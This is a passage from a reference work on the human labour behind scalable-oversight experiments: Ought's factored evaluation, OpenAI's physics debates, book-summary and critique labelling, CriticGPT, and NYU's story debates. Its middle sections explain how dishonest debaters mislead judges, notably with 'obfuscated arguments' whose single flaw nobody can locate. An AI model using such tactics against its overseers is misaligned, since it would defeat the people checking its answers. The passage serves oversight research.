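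If all judges overrate claims by about the same amount, a stricter threshold or a lower percentile corrects the error without extra labour. This probably helps to explain why Ought's lowest percentiles did best. But no threshold can separate a sound step from a misleading one that looks the same to the judges.

The judge needs different information for those steps. Ought proposed letting the second expert write rebuttals as claims, which could themselves be supported with quotes and rebutted. An expert could then have written that the subclaims about the Chinese ban leave out why the reviewer was pleased. *ART* (2026) describes a fact-checking system in which a language model writes such counterarguments. The system stops at depth two to limit computation. With people, each new rebuttal means more writing and at least one more step to judge.

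Ought also wanted simpler steps, which require larger trees. Whether this helps depends on how much simpler the steps become. Replacing a step that wrongly fails 5% of the time with three that each wrongly fail 1% of the time raises the chance of passing from 95% to 97%. If each of the three wrongly fails 2% of the time, the chance drops to 94%. Either way, the number of judgements triples. Ought had not tried any of its remedies when it published.

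### An experiment without a sequel

Ought listed several weaknesses of the test. Its own employees wrote the claims knowing the experiment's purpose, and the expert who wrote a claim also built its tree. Ought told these experts to choose claims that depth-2 trees could support well, and the trees were so small that each claim had to stay close to the text. Success on such claims would be weak evidence about harder inferences. Ought also did not preregister its analysis, and it adjusted the judges' instructions during data collection.

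The participant pool was also so small that many people judged several steps of the same tree. Someone who has seen another part of an argument no longer judges a step in isolation. Ought avoided such assignments where it could, asked participants whether they had picked up context, and discarded the judgements of those who had. No participant saw both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version of a tree. A larger pool would have reduced the problem, but Ought would have had to train more people.

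Ought hoped to show that accuracy rises with depth, and eventually to check claims about whole collections of books. It does not seem to have published a follow-up. In October, Ought (2020) wrote that it had finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, before the report on this experiment came out. It had moved on to Elicit, a tool that at first helped people make forecasts and later became a research assistant built on language models. In *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020), Ought still counted factored evaluation among the "yet unproven approaches", and wrote that human work was too expensive for the scale of reasoning it wanted.

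The later entries on Ought's *Updates* page are about funding, forecasting, Elicit and factored cognition with language models, and none is about another experiment of this kind on people. Evans (2020) announced the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. The only comment there came from Wei Dai, who found the experiments not very conclusive, asked whether this was the final update, and got no reply. In Ought's *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in August 2022, a reader asked whether anyone was still researching factored cognition. Ought's staff answered that they were not sure about research outside Elicit, then named a few interested researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind.

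## OpenAI's physics debates between people, 2019

While Ought's participants were judging claims about film reviews, a small team at OpenAI was holding debates between people about physics. Ought's judges could have closed the expertise gap by reading the review, whereas the physics judges lacked the concepts needed to solve the problem. This is closer to the position of someone supervising a machine that knows more than they do. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) compared the task to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which would encourage lazy and incorrect answers.

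### Ten minutes to judge

The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful use of concepts but little calculation. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water. One debater argued honestly for the correct answer, while the other argued for a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most 10 minutes of reading and deciding.

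Good questions were hard to find. Attentive judges had to get them wrong without help, while the debaters had to be sure of the answer. A question about slinkies was unsuitable because neither the debaters nor the experimenters could convincingly explain what the spring did in videos. With several other promising questions, the team noticed while preparing the dishonest case that a second answer was also reasonable. The team later added a "question-definer", someone with no more physics knowledge than a judge, who told the debaters what a problem's wording meant without seeing the debate or the answer. In the identity for labour per question, the search for questions counts as fixed labour in T, but a question-definer adds labour to each debate.

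### From crowd workers to an hour each

The team originally planned to have debaters take turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and to collect many judgements from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They would then compare the judges' accuracy with two baselines: their accuracy before they saw any argument, and their accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers tried to finish as fast as possible, even when the team screened for able ones.

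The team switched to better judges, who were very capable and motivated and could also question the debaters. These judges spent about an hour on a debate, six times the target, but the debates still did not work reliably. Barnes and colleagues published no success rate, so it is unclear how far short of 90% the debates fell.

Debaters spent much of the hour on arguments that never narrowed to a point the judge could settle. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater avoided answering by asking what "varying" meant and adding a question of their own. In other debates, each side ended up repeating its most persuasive point in slightly different words.

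At this stage the team gave up its statistical comparisons. It wanted honest debaters to have a large and systematic advantage, as they do in theory, and beating a baseline would not have shown that. The 90% standard was also much quicker to test. Suppose, for illustration, that judges are right 65% of the time after a debate and 55% after a single explanation. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 370 independent judgements in each condition, or more than 700 hours in total if each judgement takes an hour. But a procedure that produced 90% correct verdicts would give four or more wrong verdicts in ten debates only about 1% of the time, so ten hours of judging can be enough to reject a procedure.

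From then on the team mostly tested its own rules, with help from a few contractors, and in at least one debate Barnes played both sides. This was an efficient way to find failures, because one convincing failure can show that a rule needs changing, but it gave only weak evidence that the rules worked, especially since the standard included whether the experimenters and participants felt that dishonest answers were at a disadvantage. The team planned to bring in outside testers and offer bounties once a set of rules worked reliably.

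### One objection at a time

To stop dishonest debaters from changing the subject, the team divided each debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote an argument of two to four claims at the same time, then wrote objections to each other's argument. An argument, including the claim it supported, was limited to 250 characters, as were a debater's objections. Each debater then conceded or challenged the objections they received. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round, and this continued until no challenged objections were left or the debate reached a depth limit. To make the test deliberately harsh, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. The judge decided only the last round, reading the earlier ones for context, and whoever won that round won the debate.

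These limits keep the judge's reading short. A round contains at most 1,000 characters of arguments and objections, so four rounds come to about 4,000, which most people can read in three or four minutes. The judge decides only one step however deep the debate goes, so *s* in the identity is one, and extra rounds mainly add to the debaters' writing time. Barnes noted in an interview with Filan (2021) that a debate over a tree with 30 nodes needs three people, while factored cognition needs 30.

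Short arguments are easier to judge but more ambiguous. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower, its displacement increases, and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total displacement need not, because the air pocket no longer takes up space below the waterline. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in its displacement would make the water spill over, but its displacement doesn't increase. The debater could switch to whichever meaning suited the current objection. The honest debater had to explain the switch in 250 characters to somebody who already found displacement confusing.

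### Questioning an earlier self

The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater can put a question of up to 200 characters to a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent wrote the disputed words. The copy does not know which part of the argument has since come under attack. If it replies that "the iceberg" includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If it replies that only the ice counts, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. The debater can also ask the same question several times, for example ten, and show the judge any contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes very little of the judge's time.

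An experimenter can save a copy of a model at each statement and question the copy later. This is impossible with a person, so Barnes and colleagues proposed two substitutes, both of which add to the debaters' work.

In the first, the debaters go back whenever an answer surprises the person who asked. The opponent commits to an answer, and the two replay the debate from the round in which the disputed words appeared. Suppose a debate has four rounds of 15 minutes, and a surprise at the end concerns a phrase from the first round. The replay takes each debater another hour, and a second such surprise brings the total to three hours each. In principle the number of replays can grow exponentially, so the method depends on both people playing in good faith and explaining beforehand what they mean.

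The second substitute uses teams of two, and one member of each team stays out of the room. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, she can issue a challenge. Bob's partner then reads the debate up to the original statement and answers the same question Bob did. Alice's partner reads the whole debate and guesses which answer came from Bob's partner, and a correct guess wins the debate for Alice's team. A reader pointed out in a comment that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expected to lose should issue the challenge anyway. The researchers had not tested this version when they published. A later version dropped the guessing and let the absent partner answer the question directly.

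Either way, there are four debaters instead of two. In the invented example at the start of this reference, where each debater writes for an hour, this would raise labour per question from six hours to eight if the partners also spent an hour each. The partners might write for less than an hour, but they have to be available, and the main debaters have to write notes clear enough for the partners to answer from.

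### A flaw that nobody can find

The structured rules left one problem that the team could not fix. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this an obfuscated argument. Barnes met an example while playing both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the water would squirt equally far from both, because otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one stream would go farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the error.

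A dishonest debater can build such an argument for a false claim F by picking a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserting both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody knows which, because nobody knows whether A is true. The debater can split each assertion in the same way, giving four steps of which one is false, then eight. After five rounds of splitting there are 32 steps, and an honest debater who has to guess which branch to follow each time reaches the false one with probability 1/32.

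More judging time helps only if the judge can check a large share of the steps. In a hypothetical argument with 1,000 steps and one flaw, where each step takes three minutes to check, a judge can check 20 steps in an hour and has a 2% chance of finding the flaw. Otherwise, the judge sees 20 correct steps, just as with an honest argument. The honest arguments for the team's physics problems were long too, with around 30 nodes when less than half of the tree had been written out, and an error in almost any node could invalidate the whole argument. In two of these trees, the debaters' widest disagreement about a final step was roughly 100% versus 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which is difficult for a layperson on a question of physics.

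If a judge had time to check everything, the debaters could write out their full arguments, and there would be little need for a debate. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) adds that the version of an argument a human can judge may be too long for an AI system to write, even when the system's own reasoning is short. An expert might also sense that an argument is suspicious without being able to justify this to the judge. Barnes's example was the feeling, gained from solving many problems, that a question is easier to approach through energy than through forces.

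There is limited evidence that debaters can reliably use obfuscated arguments to their advantage. The team constructed and looked over several such arguments, but Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. Researchers at New York University did not find obfuscation to be a large problem in their later debates about short stories.

### Letting the opponent be unsure

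One reply is to stop requiring the honest opponent to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains points if she is right and loses points if she is wrong. In the last round, a human judges whether the remaining subclaim is true. In earlier rounds, Bob's probability is checked against the one implied by his estimates for the next layer of subclaims.

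Suppose Alice supports a false claim with four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob rates each subclaim 75% likely to be true but gives the whole claim almost no chance of being true, because he is confident that one of the four is wrong. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 points three times in four and loses 0.75 points otherwise, for an average of zero. Saying that 75% is too high also averages zero. Alice cannot beat Bob's estimate on average because she doesn't know which subclaim is false either.

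Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that leave Alice almost no such gain, using computation that is comparable, in a technical sense, to hers. The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the argument has to branch very little.

An honest Alice can win only if she can answer every subclaim that could come up and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in Bob's probabilities cannot change the conclusion much. The paper measures stability with a number ρ (rho), the largest factor by which errors can grow from one layer to the next. When a conclusion depends on three true subclaims, ρ is 1.5 if it needs only a majority of them, because two must fail to overturn it, and 3 if it needs all three, because any one failure is enough.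 The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ to the power of the depth, like the 4ᵈ runs in Li and colleagues' example. At five layers, before constant multipliers, that is about 8 debates for the majority argument and 243 for the one that needs every subclaim, which is as many as the full tree has leaves.

The protocol only partly solves the original problem because it rejects unstable arguments, whether true or false, and the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano described could be invalidated by a single error. An honest prover would have needed a more stable argument for the same answer, and there may not always be one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability to be more common where many pieces of uncertain evidence support a conclusion, as in empirical science, than in mathematical proofs, which they suggest checking by machine.

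The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so individual verdicts can be wrong, and "correct" means matching the final human judgement. The paper is purely theoretical. An early preprint had an error in its main theorem, which the current version corrects with a new definition of stability.

### Time, training and pay

OpenAI's two write-ups do not state how many debates took place, how long the debaters spent preparing and writing, or what anyone earned. The closest evidence on debaters' hours and pay is an August 2020 advertisement in which Barnes offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over at least two months. The preferred minimum was therefore about 40 hours, or $1,200, per debater, but the advertisement did not separate training from debating or show how many hours anyone worked. Barnes also sought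 people who were good at physics and deception to play the dishonest side, but offered them no pay at that stage.

By then the team was again planning to use judges from Mechanical Turk, who would have five minutes for the final round. It had also tried workers from Positly, another online recruitment service, but many of them judged poorly, apparently because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. Barnes and Christiano therefore introduced a short test that judges had to pass by answering all five critical reasoning questions correctly and getting at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debates would still be difficult for them.

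OpenAI gave no pass rate for the screening test, but screening can easily take longer than judging. If the test took ten minutes and one person in five passed (both figures are invented), each accepted judge would require 50 minutes of testing, as long as ten five-minute verdicts.

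## OpenAI's paid labellers on book summaries and critiques, 2021–2024

OpenAI's physics debates involved a small team and a few contractors. Over the next few years, other teams at the company paid for much more human judgement, hiring labellers to write, compare and criticise text that was used to train models. Language models did some of the reading and fault-finding for the labellers. Three papers, from 2021, 2022 and 2024, record how long some of the human work took.

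### Summarising a book in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues used factored cognition to train the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The training books averaged more than 100,000 words, but the model could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, so a simple program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage, the program joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. Two more rounds of joining and summarising usually produced a summary of the whole book. The model also saw its summaries of earlier parts to help it follow the story.

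A program split the books into passages, whereas Ought's participants had broken down questions themselves by writing sub-questions. The model wrote the lower-level summaries, as proposed in iterated amplification. Wu and colleagues thought that having people write them would be prohibitively expensive. By their timings, a labeller needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 4 minutes to summarise it, so a book of 200 passages would take about 22 hours, not counting the time to combine the summaries. One person could read and summarise the whole book in a little over 13 hours.

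Labellers judged each summary only against the text that the model had summarised. Higher up the tree, that text was a set of other summaries. This kept the judgements short, but nobody judging the upper levels could see a mistake made lower down. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The model had only that passage and summarised it as a proposal of marriage, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. Quotes from film reviews had misled Ought's judges in a similar way. Ratings of the finished book summaries were lower than ratings of any individual step, as one would expect if errors accumulate.

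### Comparing instead of writing

To train the summarising model, labellers either wrote a summary for it to imitate or chose the better of two summaries it had written. The choices trained a second model to predict which summary a labeller would prefer, and the summarising model then learned to write summaries that scored well on those predictions. Wu and colleagues estimated how many minutes each kind of work took per passage.

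| Work on one passage | Reading | Writing or choosing | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a summary | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| Making one comparison | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Each of three comparisons on the same passage | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Much of the saving comes from spreading the reading time over several questions, the term R/m in the identity for labour per question. In practice, comparisons made in threes took only 1.8 minutes each, perhaps because labellers had to read three summaries rather than six. Labellers could also have written several summaries after one reading, but when the team tried this, the summaries were very similar.

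A comparison also gives the model less information, at most one bit, while a written summary is an example of what to write. Wu and colleagues therefore tested both kinds of data on single passages, using a smaller model. Training on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 10,000 written summaries. With 10,000 of each, the model clearly did better than with 20,000 written summaries. At 6.5 minutes per written summary and 1.8 per comparison, the first mixture takes about 690 hours of labour, against 1,080 for written summaries alone, and the second about 1,380, against 2,170. Using comparisons saved about 36% of the hours in both cases, and in the second it also produced a better model. Labellers still had to write some summaries, because the model had to learn from these before its own were worth comparing.

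The project used about 100,000 labels, counting both written summaries and comparisons. Wu and colleagues did not publish the total hours or the number of comparisons. If all the labels had been comparisons at 1.8 minutes each, they would have taken 3,000 hours. A written summary generally took 10 to 15 minutes across the whole tree, so 100,000 summaries would have taken up to 25,000 hours. The true figure lies between these two, and even 3,000 hours equals 20 weeks of work by all of Ought's participants at their rate in late 2019.

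Wu and colleagues calculated that the same labour would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 books if people had read each one from beginning to end. That figure is for the top of the range of hours. The bottom of the range, 3,000 hours, would have produced summaries of about 230 books.

### Judging a whole book

Evaluating the finished summaries still required people to read the books. Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent for the model to have seen in training, and assigned two labellers to each. Each labeller read the book, wrote a summary, and then rated the models' summaries and the other labeller's.

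Reading a book took more than 12 hours on average and writing a summary took more than one, so the 80 readings required over 1,040 hours before any rating began. The largest models alone supplied 15 summaries of each book, so each labeller did about 48 minutes of reading per summary. The paper does not report how long the rating took. Labellers gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries 6 out of 7, a score some human summaries also received, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

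The two readers of a book agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better. Judgements in the middle of the tree were less reliable, because labellers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. This may be one reason labels from higher up the tree added so little. A model trained only on the opening passages of each book, and on the step that joined them, did about as well as one trained on the whole tree. The last model trained on the whole tree was worse than its predecessor, and Wu and colleagues could not establish why.

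All the labellers were fluent in English, earned an hourly wage and went through fairly extensive training materials. A second labeller often gave detailed feedback on a piece of work, and the first could reply. Wu and colleagues did not report how many pieces of work were reviewed this way, how long the reviews took, the hourly rate or the hours of training.

### Critiques as assistance

Labellers can save time by reading less or by having a model suggest what might be wrong. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave labellers a text and a short summary of one aspect of it, such as a story's setting, and asked them to list as many flaws in the summary as they could. Some labellers worked alone, while others saw eight model-written critiques, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

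The summaries came from three sources: the model, a labeller doing an honest job, and a labeller who had deliberately included a hard-to-find flaw. Six labellers worked on each question, covering every combination of source and assistance, and none had seen the text before. They had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time.

Labellers found about 50% more flaws with assistance. The share of the model's summaries they criticised rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

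Some of the additional critiques might have been wrong, since a labeller who sees eight suggestions may accept a bad one. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had the writers of the misleading summaries record the flaws they had planted, then review other labellers' critiques. Assisted labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted labellers. The writers considered 71% of the assisted critiques and 73% of the unassisted ones valid, so assistance had not made labellers noticeably less careful. But assisted labellers still missed the planted flaw more than half the time, even though the texts were no longer than about 4,000 tokens.

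Assistance had almost no effect on the time labellers took. The clearest figures come from an earlier trial, which also tested a shorter list of suggestions. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Flaws found per summary | Minutes per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 | 8.5 |
| Four | 5.82 | 1.06 | 5.5 |
| Eight | 6.26 | 1.31 | 4.8 |

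With eight suggestions, labellers spent the same time on each summary but found more flaws, so each flaw took a little over half as long to find. Saunders and colleagues pointed out that the task took people only up to around ten minutes, which left little time to save. Adding highlighted quotes to show labellers where to look in the text saved just under a minute. Highlighting the longest strings of words that a critique shared with the text saved almost as much, and this needs no trained model.

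The team had first tried critiques on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. Labellers did work faster with critiques on that task, but it was hard to tell whether they also chose better. There was no answer key, so the team measured accuracy against the combined choices of five unassisted labellers. Critiques written by people clearly improved accuracy, while the improvement from model-written ones was too small to distinguish from noise. The team dropped the experiment because detecting an effect took so much labelling.

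Training the critique model also required human labour. For the summarising task, its training data included about 15,000 critiques written by labellers and 42,000 judgements of whether a critique was helpful. At the unassisted rate of 8.5 minutes per flaw, writing the critiques would have taken roughly 2,200 hours, though the actual time may have been shorter because labellers usually criticised several answers about the same text together. Since assistance saves 3.7 minutes per flaw, the model would have to help find about 35,000 flaws to save 2,200 hours, and more to make up for the time spent on the 42,000 judgements.

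The labellers were again hourly contractors who could discuss tasks with the researchers on Slack. The researchers occasionally checked how often other labellers criticised a person's work and how much labellers agreed on rankings, generally sharing 5% of tasks between ten labellers. If this means that ten people each did the same 5% of tasks, then 100 tasks required 145 pieces of work, so checking agreement added about 45% to the labour.

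Saunders and colleagues thanked 19 labellers by name, at least 17 of whom also appear in the acknowledgements of the book project, so OpenAI spread the cost of training them over more than one study. The later paper does not give that cost, the hourly rate, or how long it took to write the misleading summaries.

### How often two labellers agreed

Labellers at OpenAI agreed with each other about equally often on quite different tasks. Two labellers chose the same summary 72% of the time in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), whose methods of training and checking labellers Wu and colleagues adopted. The rate was 73% in *WebGPT* (2021), which studied a model that answers questions using a web browser. Saunders and colleagues reported around 75% both for comparing answers and for comparing critiques of them, although judging critiques was supposed to be easier.

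Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. If every question has a right answer and labellers make mistakes independently, 75% agreement means each is right about 85% of the time. Shared mistakes would make this estimate too high. Labellers may also disagree because they want different things from a summary, in which case neither is wrong.

In the 2020 study, a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time. The majority of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time, but took three times the judging labour. If labellers and researchers were all equally reliable and erred independently, the majority would agree with the researchers about 78% of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore looks like individual noise, though this comparison would not detect mistakes that labellers and researchers share.

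OpenAI also spent labour on selecting labellers. For *WebGPT*, prospective contractors did a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked their work by hand. The researchers also completed around 100 comparisons themselves, then had every labeller do the same ones. Of the 56 contractors who supplied data, the top five produced about half of it. The other 51 needed the same trial but supplied much less data each, on average.

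### Bugs planted on purpose

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied written critiques to computer code. They took most of their questions and answers from the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and their contractors from the same pool of workers. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the language used in the tasks. They trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in answers, which required answers with known errors.

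Contractors inserted bugs into code that a model had written. After each change, the contractor described the bug as if they had just caught it in a review. They also ran an existing critic model three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The same contractor then rated four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one assembled from the contractor's own descriptions. Contractors tended to overrate their own critiques, so in the evaluations nobody rated a critique they had written.

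Planting bugs was meant to make judging easier. Contractors agreed most on whether a critique mentioned the planted bug, and much less on whether it was complete or contained trivial complaints. When they compared critiques of ordinary, low-rated code without a description of a known bug, they often disagreed about which was better overall. Agreement improved significantly when the code contained a planted bug and they could read its description. Critics trained only on unaltered code performed much worse, and McAleese and colleagues suspected that disagreement between contractors was the cause.

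Planting bugs adds labour before the judging starts, but it makes the judgements more consistent. The most important missing figure is how long this work took. Dividing the paper's totals by its averages gives about 7,300 training examples with a critique written by a person. If planting, checking and describing the bugs took half an hour per example (an invented figure), the total would be about 3,650 hours. The planted bugs were also more severe and harder to catch than those contractors had found in ordinary answers, so agreement about them may overstate how well people would agree on a model's natural mistakes.

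McAleese and colleagues timed the contractors who reviewed code without help. The contractors could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique. The answers in the training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens, whereas labellers in the 2022 study spent about six minutes criticising a summary of a much longer text. Despite the extra time, the contractors caught far fewer planted bugs than the models did. McAleese and colleagues thought this was mainly because the contractors wrote fewer comments, but also because some didn't know particular programming libraries and some bugs were very hard to spot.

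In another condition, contractors started from a critique that CriticGPT had written. They often kept or deleted its comments, and less often added their own. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred these joint critiques to unaided human ones 60% of the time, and CriticGPT's own critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. The contractors mainly helped by removing some of the problems that the model had invented. The 50-minute median is not broken down by condition, so it is unclear whether starting from a draft saved any labour.

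OpenAI also tried the critic on training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a first labeller had rated "flawless". When the critic claimed to have found a problem, a second person who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of this difference may come from which answers the critic flagged, since the 24% covers only those. Even if this selection explains most of the difference, the critic saves labour, because people reviewing only flagged answers find serious problems about four times as often.

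In a stricter test, critiques did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to difficult programming problems. Contractors saw two solutions, one that had passed the problem's tests and one that had failed, and had 20 minutes to decide which was correct without running the code. The researchers had generated many attempts at each problem to find a correct solution, but had put much less computation into the critiques, and the critic could not spot the remaining bugs. This test measured the accuracy of verdicts directly, while most of the others measured how many flaws people found or which critiques they preferred.

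For quality control, contractors had to explain their ratings, and a more experienced person reviewed a random selection of tasks. The median contractor had 14% of their tasks reviewed. These reviews would have added about 14% to the labour if each took as long as the original task. McAleese and colleagues collected data for several months but did not report how long reviews took, how many contractors worked on the project, what they were paid or how long they spent comparing critiques. They noted that few long-term studies of oversight in production had tracked contractors' productivity.

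## New York University's debates about short stories, 2022–2023

A group at New York University (NYU) tested debate on questions about short stories. As in Ought's experiments, the experts had an advantage over the judge because they had read the text and the judge had not. The stories were around 5,000 words long, much longer than Ought's film reviews. In the group's first two studies, judges who read arguments for both answers did no better than judges who did not. In the third, the researchers hid the story completely and let judges question the debaters for as long as they liked. Debate helped in that study, but each question took roughly nine times as much labour as in the first.

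### One argument for each answer

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions from *QuALITY* (2021), a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories. The researchers kept two answers to each question, the right one and a wrong one that had tempted earlier readers. Fourteen writers, hired through the freelancing website Upwork, read the stories and argued for the answers. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three short quotes from the story. A writer defended only one answer to any given question, so every question needed two writers.

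The writers earned $18 per story, plus a bonus each time a judge chose their answer. The bonus was 50 cents for a wrong answer and 10 cents for a right one, because wrong answers are harder to defend. Bonuses averaged $7.43 per story. Parrish and colleagues estimated that a story took an hour, so writers earned about $21 an hour after Upwork's fees. With 14 questions to a story, each argument took just over four minutes, including its share of the reading. If the reading took 20 minutes, writers had less than three minutes to write each argument.

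The judges were 194 workers from Mechanical Turk. They had 90 seconds with the story, the quotes and the arguments, and usually answered in about a minute. Three of them judged each question. Each question took about 13 minutes of labour, counting just over four minutes for each of the two arguments and up to 90 seconds for each of the three verdicts. The arguments cost about $3.60 and the verdicts about $1.30.

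These figures leave out recruitment. Parrish and colleagues gave 400 workers a reading test that took eight to ten minutes, and 249 passed. The testing took about 60 hours, or 19 minutes for each person who went on to judge. About a tenth of the later tasks had an obvious answer, to catch judges who were not paying attention. A separate group of judges, five per question, had already read the arguments so that the writers could receive feedback and bonuses.

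To test whether the arguments helped, Parrish and colleagues also had workers judge with only the story and quotes, and with only the story. Judges did best with quotes and no arguments. About half the questions had a wrong answer that looked tempting both to people who skimmed the story and to people who read all of it. On these questions, accuracy was 68% with the story alone, 73% with quotes, and 72% with quotes and arguments. Most of the useful labour therefore went into finding the right passages.

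Judges who spent longer on each question were no more accurate, and the earlier group had done about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds. Judges were slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer, whether or not the answer was right. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the judges said they distrusted and ignored the arguments.

### One reply to each argument

Writers in the first study did not respond to each other's arguments, which might have been why the arguments failed. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore paid a new group of Upwork writers to rebut them. The writers again took about an hour per story, though each story now had 10 to 14 questions, and earned just over $20 an hour. The two rebuttals added about ten minutes of labour per question, bringing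 the total writing time to nearly 20 minutes per question before any judging.

This time Parrish and colleagues recruited judges from Upwork too. They received 144 applications, hired 32 people, and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. In the pilot these 16 typically took 73 seconds to judge the first arguments, another 56 seconds after the rebuttals, and almost two more minutes once they could see the story. In the main experiment the judges could see the story from the start and had five minutes for each judgement.

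Judges could also abstain. At first the bonuses made abstaining worthwhile for judges who were less than 60% sure, and later for those less than 75% sure. The table gives their verdicts after the rebuttals, and its last column leaves out the abstentions.

| What judges saw besides the story | Abstain if less sure than | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
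| Quotes | 60% | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Quotes, arguments and rebuttals | 60% | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Quotes | 75% | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Quotes, arguments and rebuttals | 75% | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

The arguments made no significant difference to accuracy under either rule. The writers and the judge do the same work whether or not the judge abstains, so when the share of abstentions rose from 7% to 22%, each answered question took about 19% more labour. Some judges in the pilot resisted abstaining because they did not like to appear indecisive, so Parrish and colleagues had to explain that abstaining was part of the task.

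Members of the team reread a sample of the arguments and rebuttals and rated them above 7 out of 10 on average, so the writing was not obviously to blame. They noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, had two defensible answers, and suspected that such questions were especially unsuitable for debate.

### Hiding the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports the group's third study, which it ran in 2023. The researchers suspected that judges in the earlier studies had learned more from skimming the story than from the arguments, so they now showed judges only the passages the debaters quoted. They also let judges ask questions and decide when to end the debate, so a debater always had to expect another round in which the opponent could expose a false claim.

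The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from NYU's debate team, six were from the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. Julian Michael recalled in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the researchers had hired half of the debate team. All 19 were NYU employees, and the judges received an hourly wage that did not depend on their scores. The paper does not give the rate.

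The stories averaged 27,700 characters. A debate began with the judge stating a probability for each answer. Both debaters wrote opening statements at the same time, then the judge and the two debaters took turns. Each turn could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotes that the software marked as genuine. In consultancy, the single expert had twice the space, so a round could contain the same amount of argument and evidence as in a debate.

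One debate was about *The Cool War*, in which a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans. The judge had to decide whether he wanted them as scapegoats or wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. One debater quoted Pashkov saying that his side favoured any disturbance close to the United States, and the judge then thought it 70% likely that he wanted them to cause trouble. The opponent quoted a later scene in which Pashkov, having taken an invoice from the Cubans, leaves it in a stolen car. The judge noticed that this scene came after the sale and that the first debater had not disputed it, and ended the debate 99% sure of the scapegoat answer, which was right. In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant defended the wrong answer and the judge did not find the right one.

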